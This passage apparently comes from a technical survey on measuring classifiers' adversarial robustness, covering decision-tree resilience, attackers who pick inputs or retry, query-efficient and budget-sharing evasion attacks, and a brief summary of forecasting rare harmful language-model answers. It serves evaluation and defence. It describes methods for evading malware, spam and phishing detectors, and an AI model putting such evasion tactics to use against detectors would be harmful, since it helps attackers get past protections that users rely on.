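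False alarms could explain such a case, but so could failures that random sampling rarely finds. If the classifier fails only where one particular feature has moved in one direction by more than 90% of ε, it fails at 5% of all neighbours, and 100 random draws will almost certainly include one of them. If three features all have to move this way, the share falls to about 1 in 8,000, and 100 draws will find a failure only about 1% of the time. Failures that require several features to move are more plausible in ensembles, where several trees have to change their votes.

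### The standard tree on sensorless data

The standard depth-5 tree on the sensorless data has the largest gap between robustness and resilience. Its robustness r is 0.933, its worst-neighbour robustness is 0.401 and its resilience R̂ is 0.399. At more than half of the test inputs, the attacker cannot change the label, but could if each feature were first shifted by at most 0.03.

Many inputs probably fail together because they lie at nearly the same distance from one of the tree's thresholds. The tree separates the two classes perfectly, and if one class is tightly bunched on the feature the tree tests, an attack will be able to push all its members across the threshold at about the same radius. If so, an ordinary robustness test with δ raised from 0.20 to 0.23 would have found many of the same failures. The size of the gap therefore depends on δ happening to fall just below the radius where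 the drop occurs.

The standard ensembles on the same data are much less exposed. Their worst-neighbour robustness is only 0.05 to 0.06 below r.

### When the better model depends on the measure

On the breast cancer data, the depth-5 TREANT tree has a higher r than the standard depth-5 tree (0.941 versus 0.911) but a lower R̂ (0.793 versus 0.874). On the sensorless data, the standard tree has a much higher r than the TREANT tree (0.933 versus 0.501) but a lower R̂ (0.399 versus 0.501).

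In seven of the 24 pairs of standard and TREANT models, the order of the two models changes when they are ranked by R̂ instead of r. The table gives R as a range wherever R̂ and worst-neighbour robustness differ.

| Models | r, standard | r, TREANT | R, standard | R, TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, depth 3 | 0.904 | 0.941 | 0.874 | 0.859 |
| Breast cancer, depth 5 | 0.911 | 0.941 | 0.874 | 0.793 |
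| Breast cancer, depth 7 | 0.904 | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.793 |
| Breast cancer, 7 trees | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.881–0.926 | 0.874–0.889 |
| Breast cancer, 9 trees | 0.941 | 0.956 | 0.889–0.933 | 0.867–0.889 |
| Sensorless, depth 3 | 0.763 | 0.501 | 0.461 | 0.501 |
| Sensorless, depth 5 | 0.933 | 0.501 | 0.399–0.401 | 0.501 |

In the five single-tree pairs, the two models do change order on these test sets. With nine trees, the standard ensemble is at least as resilient as the other, and with seven, the ranges overlap too much to tell.

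The choice of depth can also depend on the measure. Among the standard sensorless trees, depth 5 has a higher r than depth 3 (0.933 versus 0.763) but a lower R.

The breast cancer result rests on few patients. At depth 5, TREANT's lead on r amounts to about four test inputs. Even if the trees differed only on those four inputs, two equally robust trees would produce a four-to-none split one time in eight. The standard tree's lead on R̂ is about 11 inputs, or between 1.6 and 3.3 standard errors, depending on how many failures the two trees share. TREANT's lead on r may therefore be luck, and its tree is probably less resilient than the standard one. The sensorless test set is much larger, and the difference in resilience there at depth 5 is about five standard errors or more.

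When the attack and the neighbourhood are balls in the same norm, R is r at radius δ + ε. Two models therefore rank differently on r and R when their curves of r against the radius cross between δ and δ + ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such crossings among neural networks on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1/255, a network trained on attacked examples withstood attack on 62% of images, and one trained with a provable defence on 57%. The figures were 32% and 43% at 4/255, and 8% and 27% at 8/255. With δ = 1/255 and ε = 3/255, the network with the provable defence therefore has the lower r and the higher R, at least as far as attacks can measure them.

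Risse and colleagues also prove that curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of radii with no radius in common, they construct data and two classifiers where the first is more robust at every radius on one list and less robust at every radius on the other. A higher R at one ε therefore doesn't guarantee a higher R at another. They recommend plotting the whole curve. Of the 22 papers they surveyed from three leading conferences, 12 gave results for only one radius.

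### Inputs just beyond the training radius

Risse and colleagues describe a mechanism that could explain the breast cancer reversal. A training method that targets one fixed radius may move the decision boundary only until its distance from the data is just over that radius. The model then scores well at δ but has almost no margin left for ε. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly for TREANT.

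The best evidence for a gap between robustness and resilience comes from neural networks. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) tested a well-known MNIST network trained on attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. They compared it with their own network, which they trained without a fixed radius, letting each attacked example move anywhere closer to its original than to training examples of other classes. The two networks were nearly equally accurate under attacks of up to 0.3, but at 0.4 the fixed-radius network was 2.6% accurate and the other was 76.3% accurate. With δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the two networks would therefore have nearly the same r but very different resilience, although the 76.3% may be too high because it comes from only two attacks.

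The data did not make this collapse inevitable. Risse and colleagues measured a distance of at least 0.88 between MNIST images of different digits, so balls of radius 0.4 around them do not overlap. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell retrained the fixed-radius network at 0.4, the sharp drop moved to 0.4, but the network became less robust below 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they found no comparable advantage, and the two methods did equally well on average across all the radii they tested.

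Other results are mixed. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks bend near their training radius of 0.1, and called this a possible sign of overfitting. One network was for MNIST and the other for pictures of clothing. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) reports that training at one radius also helps at much larger ones, but that its own measure, which reflects how rare successful attacks are around an input, peaks locally at the training radius.

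The tree results support the hypothesis on only some datasets. On breast cancer, the drop from r to worst-neighbour robustness was larger for the TREANT model than for the standard one at every size. On diabetes, it was larger for the TREANT ensembles but not for the single trees. On cod-rna and sensorless, it was smaller for the TREANT models at every size. The largest drop was in a standard tree, which had no training radius, so data can also bunch just beyond δ by coincidence.

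A direct test would be to train TREANT at several radii and measure R at a fixed δ and ε. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* notes that the training and test radii can differ, though researchers usually set them equal, and it tunes the training radius separately. However, it selects models by accuracy and by robustness at the test radius, and doesn't report how they perform at larger radii.

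### More neighbours and larger neighbourhoods

Calzavara and colleagues also tracked how worst-neighbour robustness falls as they add synthetic test sets, starting with the most robust sets to be conservative. For standard five-tree ensembles, fewer than 20 sets lowered the score by about 0.05 on sensorless and 0.04 on cod-rna. All 100 sets lowered it by 0.060 and 0.047, so the last 80 added little. Most of the lost inputs must therefore have many bad neighbours. Twenty draws will find a bad neighbour 88% of the time if a tenth of an input's neighbours are bad, but just 18% of the time if only 1% are.

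In a nine-tree TREANT ensemble on the diabetes data, resilience falls further below robustness as ε grows. Robustness r is 0.740, and at ε = 0.01 resilience R is between 0.688 and 0.695. As ε rises to 0.05, R̂ and worst-neighbour robustness both fall to about 0.60 and stay within 0.02 of each other, so the analysis loses little precision as the neighbourhood grows. The drop is about 0.05 for the first 0.01 of ε and about half that for each further 0.01. A cluster of inputs that training left just out of the attacker's reach could explain the larger first drop, but the difference amounts to only a handful of the 154 patients.

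### Limits of the evidence

A test set made up of every input's worst neighbour is very unlikely to occur. For the standard seven-tree ensemble on cod-rna, about 550 inputs would all have to be replaced by bad neighbours. The ensemble scores 0.640 on that set, while the lowest score Calzavara and colleagues report for a single random set at the same ε is 0.676. On sensorless data, the corresponding scores are 0.935 and 0.985, the latter matching the score on the original test set. In a random set, gains partly offset losses, whereas worst-neighbour robustness counts only the losses. Worst-neighbour robustness therefore confirms that R̂ reflects real weaknesses, but it does not predict the score on another test set.

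Neighbours' true labels are uncertain here too. This matters most for breast cancer, where δ is large compared with the distance between the classes, so some of the TREANT tree's losses may be at neighbours whose true diagnosis differs from that of the original instance.

The 48 models also provide less evidence than readers might expect from that many. The standard sensorless trees of depth 5 and depth 7 have identical scores in every column, as do the TREANT breast cancer trees, probably because the deeper trees had no useful splits left to make. Each result comes from a single train-test split. The largest ensemble has nine trees, whereas Naik and colleagues analysed ensembles of up to 100. On sensorless data, the gap between r and R̂ for standard ensembles grew from 0.066 with five trees to 0.087 with nine, while the confirmed part shrank from 0.060 to 0.050. For larger ensembles, R̂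 alone could therefore exaggerate the loss.

The attacks are also synthetic, since they permit the same change to every feature and don't have to produce a working program or a plausible patient record. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* criticises earlier work for choosing radii arbitrarily, and sets its own so that an attack flips about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary random forest labels correctly. In the standard seven-tree ensembles of Calzavara and colleagues, the attack flips 9% on diabetes and 11% on cod-rna, but only about 2% on breast cancer and sensorless, so by that standard the attacks are mildest on the two datasets with reversals.

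No published study appears to have repeated the comparison on boosted trees or neural networks. Training time is one practical obstacle to repeating it with TREANT on a larger scale. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, TREANT took a median of 2,905 seconds to train on a dataset of 351 examples, compared with 0.53 seconds for a rival method called Groot, and did not finish within the 48-hour limit on the larger datasets.

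Later work has used parts of the idea. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) reuses the stability analysis to look for discrimination, but does not compare r with R. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) covers boosted trees. It calculates how likely a randomly disturbed test input is to keep its predicted label. This weights neighbours by their probability but includes no attacker. Naik and colleagues wrote in 2026 that research on verifying tree ensembles had mainly dealt with robustness around individual inputs.

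*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that a neural network can pass certification on its training and validation data with no guarantee that the certificate holds for future samples. The proof uses specially constructed data distributions, so it shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

A repeat on boosted trees would need only an existing exact verifier, which could compute both worst-neighbour robustness and R itself. For neural networks, published curves of robust accuracy against the radius contain estimates of R.

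## Attackers who choose which inputs to attack

The scores r and R both count every test input once. This is appropriate when the attacker has to attack every input or gets one at random. Many attackers can choose which inputs to attack, and their choice depends on what they want.

An attacker who has written a malicious file to break into one company wants that file to get past the company's detector, and gains nothing if other files do. A fraud ring with many accounts may need only one of them, no matter which, to escape detection. A spammer wants to deliver as many messages as possible for as little money and effort as possible.

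### Who picks the starting input

Most research on evasion attacks assumes that the attacker cannot choose which input to attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than fifty papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it only slightly.

Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real situations that fit these rules. Some attackers do need one particular input. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to stream that match, so a copyright filter's mistakes on other videos are no help. But the change need not be small, because viewers will tolerate cropping or a picture filmed off a television screen. An evaluator who tests only small changes will therefore overstate the filter's robustness. To show how much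 this can matter, Gilmer and colleagues took a well-known MNIST network that withstands changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and found it 0% robust to an attack that altered only the background pixels, by any amount, so that the digit stayed legible.

In other cases, the attacker also picks the starting input. A group of people banned from an area may try to get any one of its members past a face recognition system. A troll may want to get any objectionable picture onto a social network. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen malicious file.

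It is more informative to let A(x) describe changes to one input and to account for the attacker's choice among inputs separately. If A(x) instead contained every file that would serve the attacker's purpose, it would be the same set for every malicious x, and a single file that the detector missed would make it non-robust at all of them. Practically every detector would then score 0 on malicious files.

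### One success in many tries

Suppose the fraud ring opens k accounts. Let r be the detector's robustness on fraudulent accounts only, since legitimate ones are of no use to the ring. If the ring's accounts are independent draws from the same population as the test accounts, the detector is robust at each with probability r, and at all k with probability r^k. The chance that at least one account gets through is therefore

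1 − r^k.

At r = 0.95 and k = 50, r^k is 0.08, so the ring succeeds 92% of the time. The last column of the table gives the smallest k at which the ring is at least 50% likely to succeed.

| Score r | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 200 | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% | 69 |
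| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 693 |

A try here means a new account. Altering the same account again doesn't help the ring, because r is defined for an attacker who already finds the best version in A(x).

The formula also counts accounts that the detector gets wrong before anyone attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for a mistake. If the detector recognises 97% of fraudulent accounts, a ring that opens 50 and alters none of them still has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. The attack success rate over correctly classified accounts excludes these existing errors. With accuracy at 0.97 and r at 0.95, using that rate gives a 65% chance of at least one success over 50 accounts, when the true figure is 92%.

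Errors on unaltered inputs also count against defences that gain robustness by giving up accuracy. Take one detector with an accuracy of 0.99 and r = 0.90, and another with an accuracy of 0.95 and r = 0.94. The second is hardly better against a skilled ring with 50 accounts, which succeeds 95.5% of the time instead of 99.5%. It is much worse against a ring of the same size that alters nothing, which succeeds 92% of the time instead of 39%. Gilmer and colleagues found that many published defences lowered accuracy, and argue that evaluators should assume this makes a system less secure unless someone shows otherwise.

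In the same paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues instead that the trade-off should depend on how often attackers are present, and that "never" and "always" are both usually unrealistic. In a comparison the paper reproduces, one hardened image classifier is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. This reasoning suits an operator who cares about the total number of errors, but it helps less against the ring, which needs only one error.

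The calculation's weakest assumption is that the tries are independent. Suppose the ring creates its 50 accounts with five scripts, ten accounts per script, and the detector treats all accounts from one script alike. The ring then has only five independent tries, and its chance of getting at least one account through falls from 92% to 23%. The expected number of accounts that get through is still 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, because each script that succeeds gets all ten of its accounts through.

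An attacker can also exploit the differences between inputs. Suppose fraudulent accounts come in 20 equally common kinds, and the detector misses every account of one kind and catches all the others, so that r = 0.95. A ring that opens 20 accounts at random hits the weak kind 64% of the time, while a ring that opens one of each kind is certain to hit it. If each input on its own gets through with probability 1 − r, the chance that at least one of k inputs gets through is between 1 − r and k(1 − r), however the outcomes depend on each other.

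### When the test set shows no failures

The difference between r = 0.99 and r = 0.999 matters a great deal when an attacker has many tries, but test sets measure it poorly. Suppose a detector is robust at all 200 files in its test set. With 95% confidence, that rules out only values of r below 0.985. If r is 0.985, an attacker with 200 independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

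The two figures match for any size of test set. If r is low enough that a perfect score on n inputs would happen only 5% of the time, an attacker with n tries has a 95% chance of at least one success. A clean test on 200 files is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will withstand an attacker who tries 200 files, and even weaker evidence that it will withstand one who tries 20,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work on the same problem for language models, where a test may contain hundreds or thousands of queries while the deployed model answers billions. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so query i has some probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer. If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

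1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of k independent queries has the same probability pᵢ = 1 − r of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 1 − r^k. This can be high even when each pᵢ is very small. With 100,000 queries and a 1 in 20,000 chance of a harmful answer on each, it is about 99%.

These probabilities are more informative than a list of passes and failures, because a query that failed to draw out a harmful answer may still have come close. Jones and colleagues transform each p into the score −log(−log p). They find that the score of the top 1 in n queries tends to rise linearly with log n, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

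The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 queries, were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical model. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a model with no harmful answers in testing will produce some when it receives more queries, but too rough to estimate the risk precisely.

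The experiments cover deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, with queries from the same source. They also assume that attackers do not adapt. An attacker who sees which queries nearly succeed and writes more like them should succeed more often than forecast.

An ordinary classifier gives an input the same label every time, so each pᵢ is 0 or 1 and the method has nothing to extrapolate. An evaluator could replace pᵢ with the distance from each input to the nearest wrong label, then use the smallest distances in a test set to try to forecast the smallest distance among 100,000 new files and see whether it falls below δ. This would work only if the number of inputs falls smoothly as the distance approaches zero. That condition may sometimes fail, because the standard trees on the sensorless data probably have many inputs at nearly the same distance.

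### Ranking inputs by cost

The spam sender wants many successful attacks. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) study attackers of this kind, who can see a classifier's output for the inputs they submit but not its internal workings. Each submission, or query, costs money and risks detection. The researchers argue that a realistic attacker with a large pool of inputs will start with those that seem likely to need the fewest queries.

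They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the number of queries needed for a successful attack varied enormously between images. On ImageNet, they set aside three images out of 100 that took a single query each. The tenth of the remaining images that needed the fewest queries took 1,522 each on average, compared with a mean of 14,828 for the whole pool. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 51 and 933.

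An attacker doesn't know in advance how many queries each image will need and has to estimate this. The table compares the total number of queries when the attacker ranks images by these estimates, attacks them in random order, or knows the best order.

| Target and pool | Successes wanted | Ranked | Random order | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, 1,000 images | 10 | 20 | 24,054 | 10 |
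| | 100 | 826 | 251,917 | 108 |
| Standard ImageNet network, 100 images | 1 | 28 | 15,046 | 1 |
| | 10 | 78,844 | 285,855 | 34,949 |

Ranking saved 72% of the queries needed for ten successes on ImageNet, and over 99% on CIFAR-10.

Ranking explains only part of this difference. The random-order attacker keeps working on each image until it succeeds or reaches a limit, so it wastes thousands of queries on hard images that the other attacker puts off. A fairer test gives both attackers one query per image. In that test, on the same CIFAR-10 network, ten successes took 20 queries with ranking and 101 without, or about 80% fewer. Ranking can also take more queries than random order. With a simpler attack on ImageNet, the first success took 32,490 queries in ranked order and 22,178 in random order.

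The order of attack does not affect r. If both attackers work through the whole pool with the same limit per image, they succeed on the same images, and r depends only on the total number of successes. A defender would learn much more about the spam sender from a plot of successes against queries, because two classifiers with the same r could differ greatly in how many queries the first ten successes take.

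Attackers who have their own copy of the classifier don't need to pay for queries, but their computing time is still limited. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, notes that they have to decide how much of it to use on each input, and should stop working on an input once an attack on it succeeds. He also describes attackers who can't try many times, because a service may ban an account that seems to be experimenting or because the input may arrive too late to test several versions. Bans don't stop attackers who have a copy of the classifier, since they can test inputs privately and submit only those that work.

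Instead of counting queries, an evaluator can give more weight to the inputs an attacker is likely to choose. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, do this with a weight of

e^(−α × margin),

where the margin is the classifier's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in a wrong one, measured after the attack. Dividing by the sum of all the weights turns them into probabilities of attack. At α = 0 every input counts equally, which gives the ordinary score. At α = 2, an input that the classifier gets wrong with full confidence counts 55 times as much as one it gets right with full confidence.

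With α = 2, the score of one CIFAR-10 network fell from 53.38% to 19.78%, and an MNIST network's fell from 95.59% to 52.15%. A drop is almost inevitable, because the weights favour inputs on which the attack has already worked, and as α grows the score approaches 0 for any classifier that fails on even one input. Zeng and colleagues also chose α themselves instead of estimating it from real attackers. More usefully, they showed that the weighting can change which classifier looks better. They trained a second MNIST network with extra emphasis on vulnerable images. It scored slightly lower than the first on the ordinary measure, at 95.20%, but much higher on the weighted one, at 66.71%.

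### What real attackers do

All these calculations assume that the attacker finds the best change to each input. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics. Gradients show how each small change to an input would shift the classifier's output, and many attacks in research papers depend on them. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradient-based attacks. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been around for decades.

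Query counts may also be a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. An attacker short of time might well prefer the solution with more queries, so the savings that Suya and colleagues measured may not carry over to attackers whose main constraint is labour.

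Operators can also make repeated attempts harder. At Facebook, the first layers of the spam detection system are meant to block attacks at scale, including repeated querying, and spammers don't get the verdict immediately. A spammer has to get past every layer, so a robustness score for one classifier doesn't measure the spammer's success rate against the whole system.

This evidence misses attacks that nobody notices, which don't end up in an incident database, and phishing pages that a detector confidently accepts, which are not among its uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes a similar view of network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders normally can't see or query the classifier. However, it cites earlier work by Apruzzese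 and co-authors for the lack of real cases, so it is not independent confirmation.

A study of phishing emails comes closer to showing how attackers choose their targets. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, examined messages that got past all the filters at five companies between January and October 2024. Each month the companies receive over 60 million emails, and their filters stop 17% of them as spam or malicious. Employees report about 14,000 of the delivered messages as suspicious, and experts confirm about 500 as malicious. That is about one confirmed miss for every 20,000 messages stopped, but still 25 malicious emails every working day. The true number is higher, since employees don't notice or report everything.

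Most of these attacks were small and carefully planned. Of the 1,551 messages that led to a working fake login page, 73.3% imitated the login page of one of the five companies, though employees may be especially good at spotting fakes of their own login page, which would inflate this figure. Typically, a phishing domain appeared in only one reported message, and the attackers had registered it 24 days before sending the email, probably because filters distrust new domains. These attackers seem to put their effort into a few good attempts against a chosen company rather than ranking a large pool of messages.

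Compared with the success rate implied by r, simple tactics lower an attacker's chance of success on each try, but choosing which inputs to attack and trying repeatedly raise the chance of success overall. Neither study measures both effects. The data are from 2022 and 2024, so the resources an attack requires may have changed since.

### What resilience adds

Resilience, R, is the right score for an attacker who receives a random input and may swap it for any of its neighbours before attacking, provided the attacker can move between neighbours in small steps and neighbours share the same correct label. With k independent inputs, this attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − R^k. In the experiments of Calzavara and colleagues, R̂ was typically about 0.05 below r. If r is 0.95 and R is 0.90, being able to swap inputs raises the attacker's chance of at least one success in 50 tries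 from 92% to 99.5%, and lowers the number of tries needed for an even chance from 14 to 7.

The correction is large per try, but it doesn't model a free choice among inputs. A malware author whose file is hard to disguise can switch to a different program that does the same job, and no sensible neighbourhood of the first file contains the second. In the ten-input example, an attacker who can choose freely takes the input that the classifier already gets wrong, and succeeds whatever δ and ε are. R also leaves out the resources an attack requires, the number of tries and any similarity between tries. An evaluator has to supply these separately, whether starting from r or R.

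The plain per-input score is the right measure when the attacker cannot choose the input. For the person streaming the boxing match, 1 − r is the chance that the attack works, if the match is a typical video and A(x) contains everything viewers would accept. If the defender knows which input the attacker will use, a verifier's result for that input is better than any average.

The plain score is also the right measure when the attacker tries every input and the defender cares about the total number of successful attacks. The expected number of successes among k inputs is k(1 − r), even if the inputs resemble one another. If a spammer finds the best version of each of a million messages and r is 0.95, about 50,000 should get through. This estimate holds only if the test set has the same mix of spam as the spammer sends.

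## Attackers who spread one budget over many inputs

Under the score r, the attacker has the same limit δ on every input and cannot use what is left over from an easy input to flip a hard one. In the ten-input example at δ = 0.5, the attacker flips the inputs at distances 0.2 and 0.4, which takes a total change of 0.6. The limit allows a total of 5 across the ten inputs, so 88% goes unused.

A spammer who pays writers by the hour has no fixed limit on the change to each message, because time saved on an easy message can go into a harder one. An average budget, b, fits this attacker better because it limits the mean change over all inputs and lets the attacker choose how much to change each one.

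### The Wasserstein distance

Papers on average budgets usually state the limit as a Wasserstein distance between the original inputs and the altered ones. This distance comes from optimal transport, which *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes as the theory of moving several items at once from one configuration to another with the least effort.

Suppose two inputs with the same label each have one feature, with values 0 and 3, and the attacked set has the values 0.5 and 3.5. Moving 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 shifts the inputs by an average of 0.5. Moving 0 to 3.5 and 3 to 0.5 produces the same attacked set but shifts them by an average of 3. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average shift among all ways of turning the first set into the second, here 0.5. In work on evasion attacks, every input must also keep its correct label when it moves.

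The distance also has an order, p, which controls how heavily large changes count. If the attacker changes input i by dᵢ, a budget b of order p requires

((d₁ᵖ + d₂ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p) ≤ b.

At order 1 the left side is the plain mean. At order 2 it is the root mean square, so a change twice as large uses four times as much of the budget. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and at order infinity the left side is the largest dᵢ. No input may then change by more than b, which is the usual per-input limit with δ = b.

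For the same b, lowering the order never weakens the attacker. For example, if every change is at most 0.5, the average change is also at most 0.5, so any attack allowed by the per-input limit also fits the average budget.

The name "Wasserstein" can mislead. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) measures the Wasserstein distance between a single image and its altered version, so it limits the change to each input separately.

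### Flipping the nearest inputs first

An attacker whose budget limits the average change across inputs must choose which inputs to change. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) show that, for Wasserstein distance of order 1, this is a fractional knapsack problem, like filling a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods to maximize their total value. Each misclassified input counts equally, so the best plan is to change the inputs nearest to a wrong label first and continue to more distant ones until the budget runs out.

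With b = 0.5, the attacker has a total budget of 5 for the ten inputs. The first input is already wrong and uses none of it. The next six, at distances from 0.2 to 1.2, use 4.2 together. The remaining 0.8 is just over half of the 1.5 that the next input needs. Counting that fraction, about 7.5 of the ten inputs end up wrong, and accuracy falls to 0.25.

Counting half an input makes sense if each test input represents a tenth of a large population, since the attacker can then alter part of that tenth. If the inputs are ten actual files, the last 0.8 of the budget has no effect and accuracy is 0.3. On a test set of 10,000 images, the two ways of counting change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

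The same calculation works at any other finite order p, with each distance raised to the power p, and inputs can be split. The table includes the second classifier from the earlier comparison, whose distances are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and seven values of 0.55.

| Order of the budget, b = 0.5 | Accuracy, first classifier | Accuracy, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean change) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 (root mean square) | 0.38 | 0 |
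| 10 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Infinity (per-input limit) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The second classifier collapses because its robust inputs are only just out of reach, which is also why its resilience was so low.

Apart from any split input, an average-budget score is an ordinary robustness score at a larger radius. At order 1, the attacker flips exactly the first classifier's inputs that lie within 1.2 of a wrong label, and r at δ = 1.2 is 0.3. A plot of r against the radius is therefore enough to compute the score for any b and any order. For a single decision tree, the exact distances are practical to compute, and the score can then be found by sorting and adding them.

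The per-input attacker at δ = 0.5 makes a mean change of 0.06. By the equivalence, an average-budget attacker with b = 0.06 would flip the same two inputs and no others. The average-budget attacker does more damage at b = 0.5 only because it can use the 88% of the budget that the per-input limit left unused.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright give a convenient test for whether a classifier meets a target. The worst-case error is at most a share ρ of inputs exactly when

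ρ × (mean distance of the closest share ρ of inputs) ≥ b.

In the example, the closest 70% of inputs have a mean distance of 0.6, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 is below 0.5, so the error can exceed 70%. For the closest 80%, the product is 0.57, so the error cannot exceed 80%. Distances further out don't affect the error, so increasing the last input's distance from 3 to 30 would raise the classifier's mean distance considerably without reducing the error this attacker can cause.

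### Results on image classifiers

For large neural networks, researchers must estimate these distances by searching for nearby inputs that the network mislabels. Before 2023, papers that used average budgets to motivate a training method still tested the trained networks with per-input attacks. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built an attack for the average budget and ran it on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. With a budget of 8/255, the networks' average accuracy was 57.66% under the per-input attack and 45.46% under an average budget of order 2. With a Euclidean distance budget of 0.5, the figures were 75.78% and 61.69%.

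The drop is easy to miss with the wrong attack objective. With two objectives that work well in per-input attacks, the average-budget attack left accuracies of 61.32% and 79.00%, both higher than under the supposedly weaker per-input attacker. These objectives reward the attack for pushing misclassified images further into the wrong class, which is harmless under a per-input limit but wastes a shared budget. Bai and colleagues found the drop by giving the attack no reward for changing images that are already misclassified.

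Their attack still missed much of the possible damage. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025, revised 2026), Le, Dao and colleagues split the problem into two stages. They first look for a misclassified point near each image and move it back towards the original until it is only just on the wrong side of the boundary. They then solve the packing problem to decide which images to alter. The table shows the lowest accuracy any of their attacks reached on one small network per dataset. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

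| Dataset (budget) | No attack | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, the 2023 attack run by itself left robustness at 46.71% at order 2. Across ten CIFAR-10 networks, it left an average of 45.6%, while the new method left 29.5%, so the first published measurements overstated robustness considerably. The newer figures may also be too high, because a search can miss the nearest wrong label.

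The CIFAR-10 row also shows how much of the budget a per-input limit leaves unused. The per-input attack flips 29% of the images, so even if each of these needed the full 8/255, the mean change over all images would be only 2.3/255. At order 1 the attacker flips 72% of the images, changing these by an average of no more than about 11/255, so many images evidently need a change only slightly larger than 8/255 to flip.

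The order can change which network scores higher. Le and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks from 2023 with the same architecture. Under the per-input limit, the first scored 67.5% and the second 65.8%. The second scored higher at order 2 (40.8% against 34.7%) and at order 1 (27.7% against 21.7%). All five of their search methods gave the same ranking at these two lower orders. Like reversals between r and R, this reversal can happen only if the two networks' curves of r against the radius cross.

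A much larger network beat the second one by almost six points when each input had its own budget, but it also fell behind at orders 2 and 1. It trailed by only 1 to 2 points there, so a better search might reverse those results.

Many papers on this kind of robustness report the worst-case loss, which measures how wrong the network's confidence levels are, instead of the worst-case error. Le and colleagues prove that with cross-entropy, the most common loss, a classifier that withstands every allowed attack can have a higher worst-case loss than one that fails on nearly all inputs. This is because cross-entropy penalises correct answers given with low confidence, which don't help an attacker.

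*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves a limit on how much accuracy an attacker can remove from classifiers that add random noise to each input before labelling it. The noisy versions of two nearby inputs overlap, so moving an input by d lowers its chance of a correct label by at most h(d). If h rises ever more slowly as d grows, the average drop over all inputs is at most h of the average distance. An attacker who can move inputs by an average of b therefore lowers accuracy by at most h(b), however they divide the budget. With Gaussian noise, an average change of half the noise's standard deviation lowers accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

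An evaluator can also use an ordinary verifier to get a lower bound on the true accuracy. For each input, the verifier proves a distance within which no wrong label lies, and the packing calculation uses those distances to compute the bound.

### Training against a shared budget

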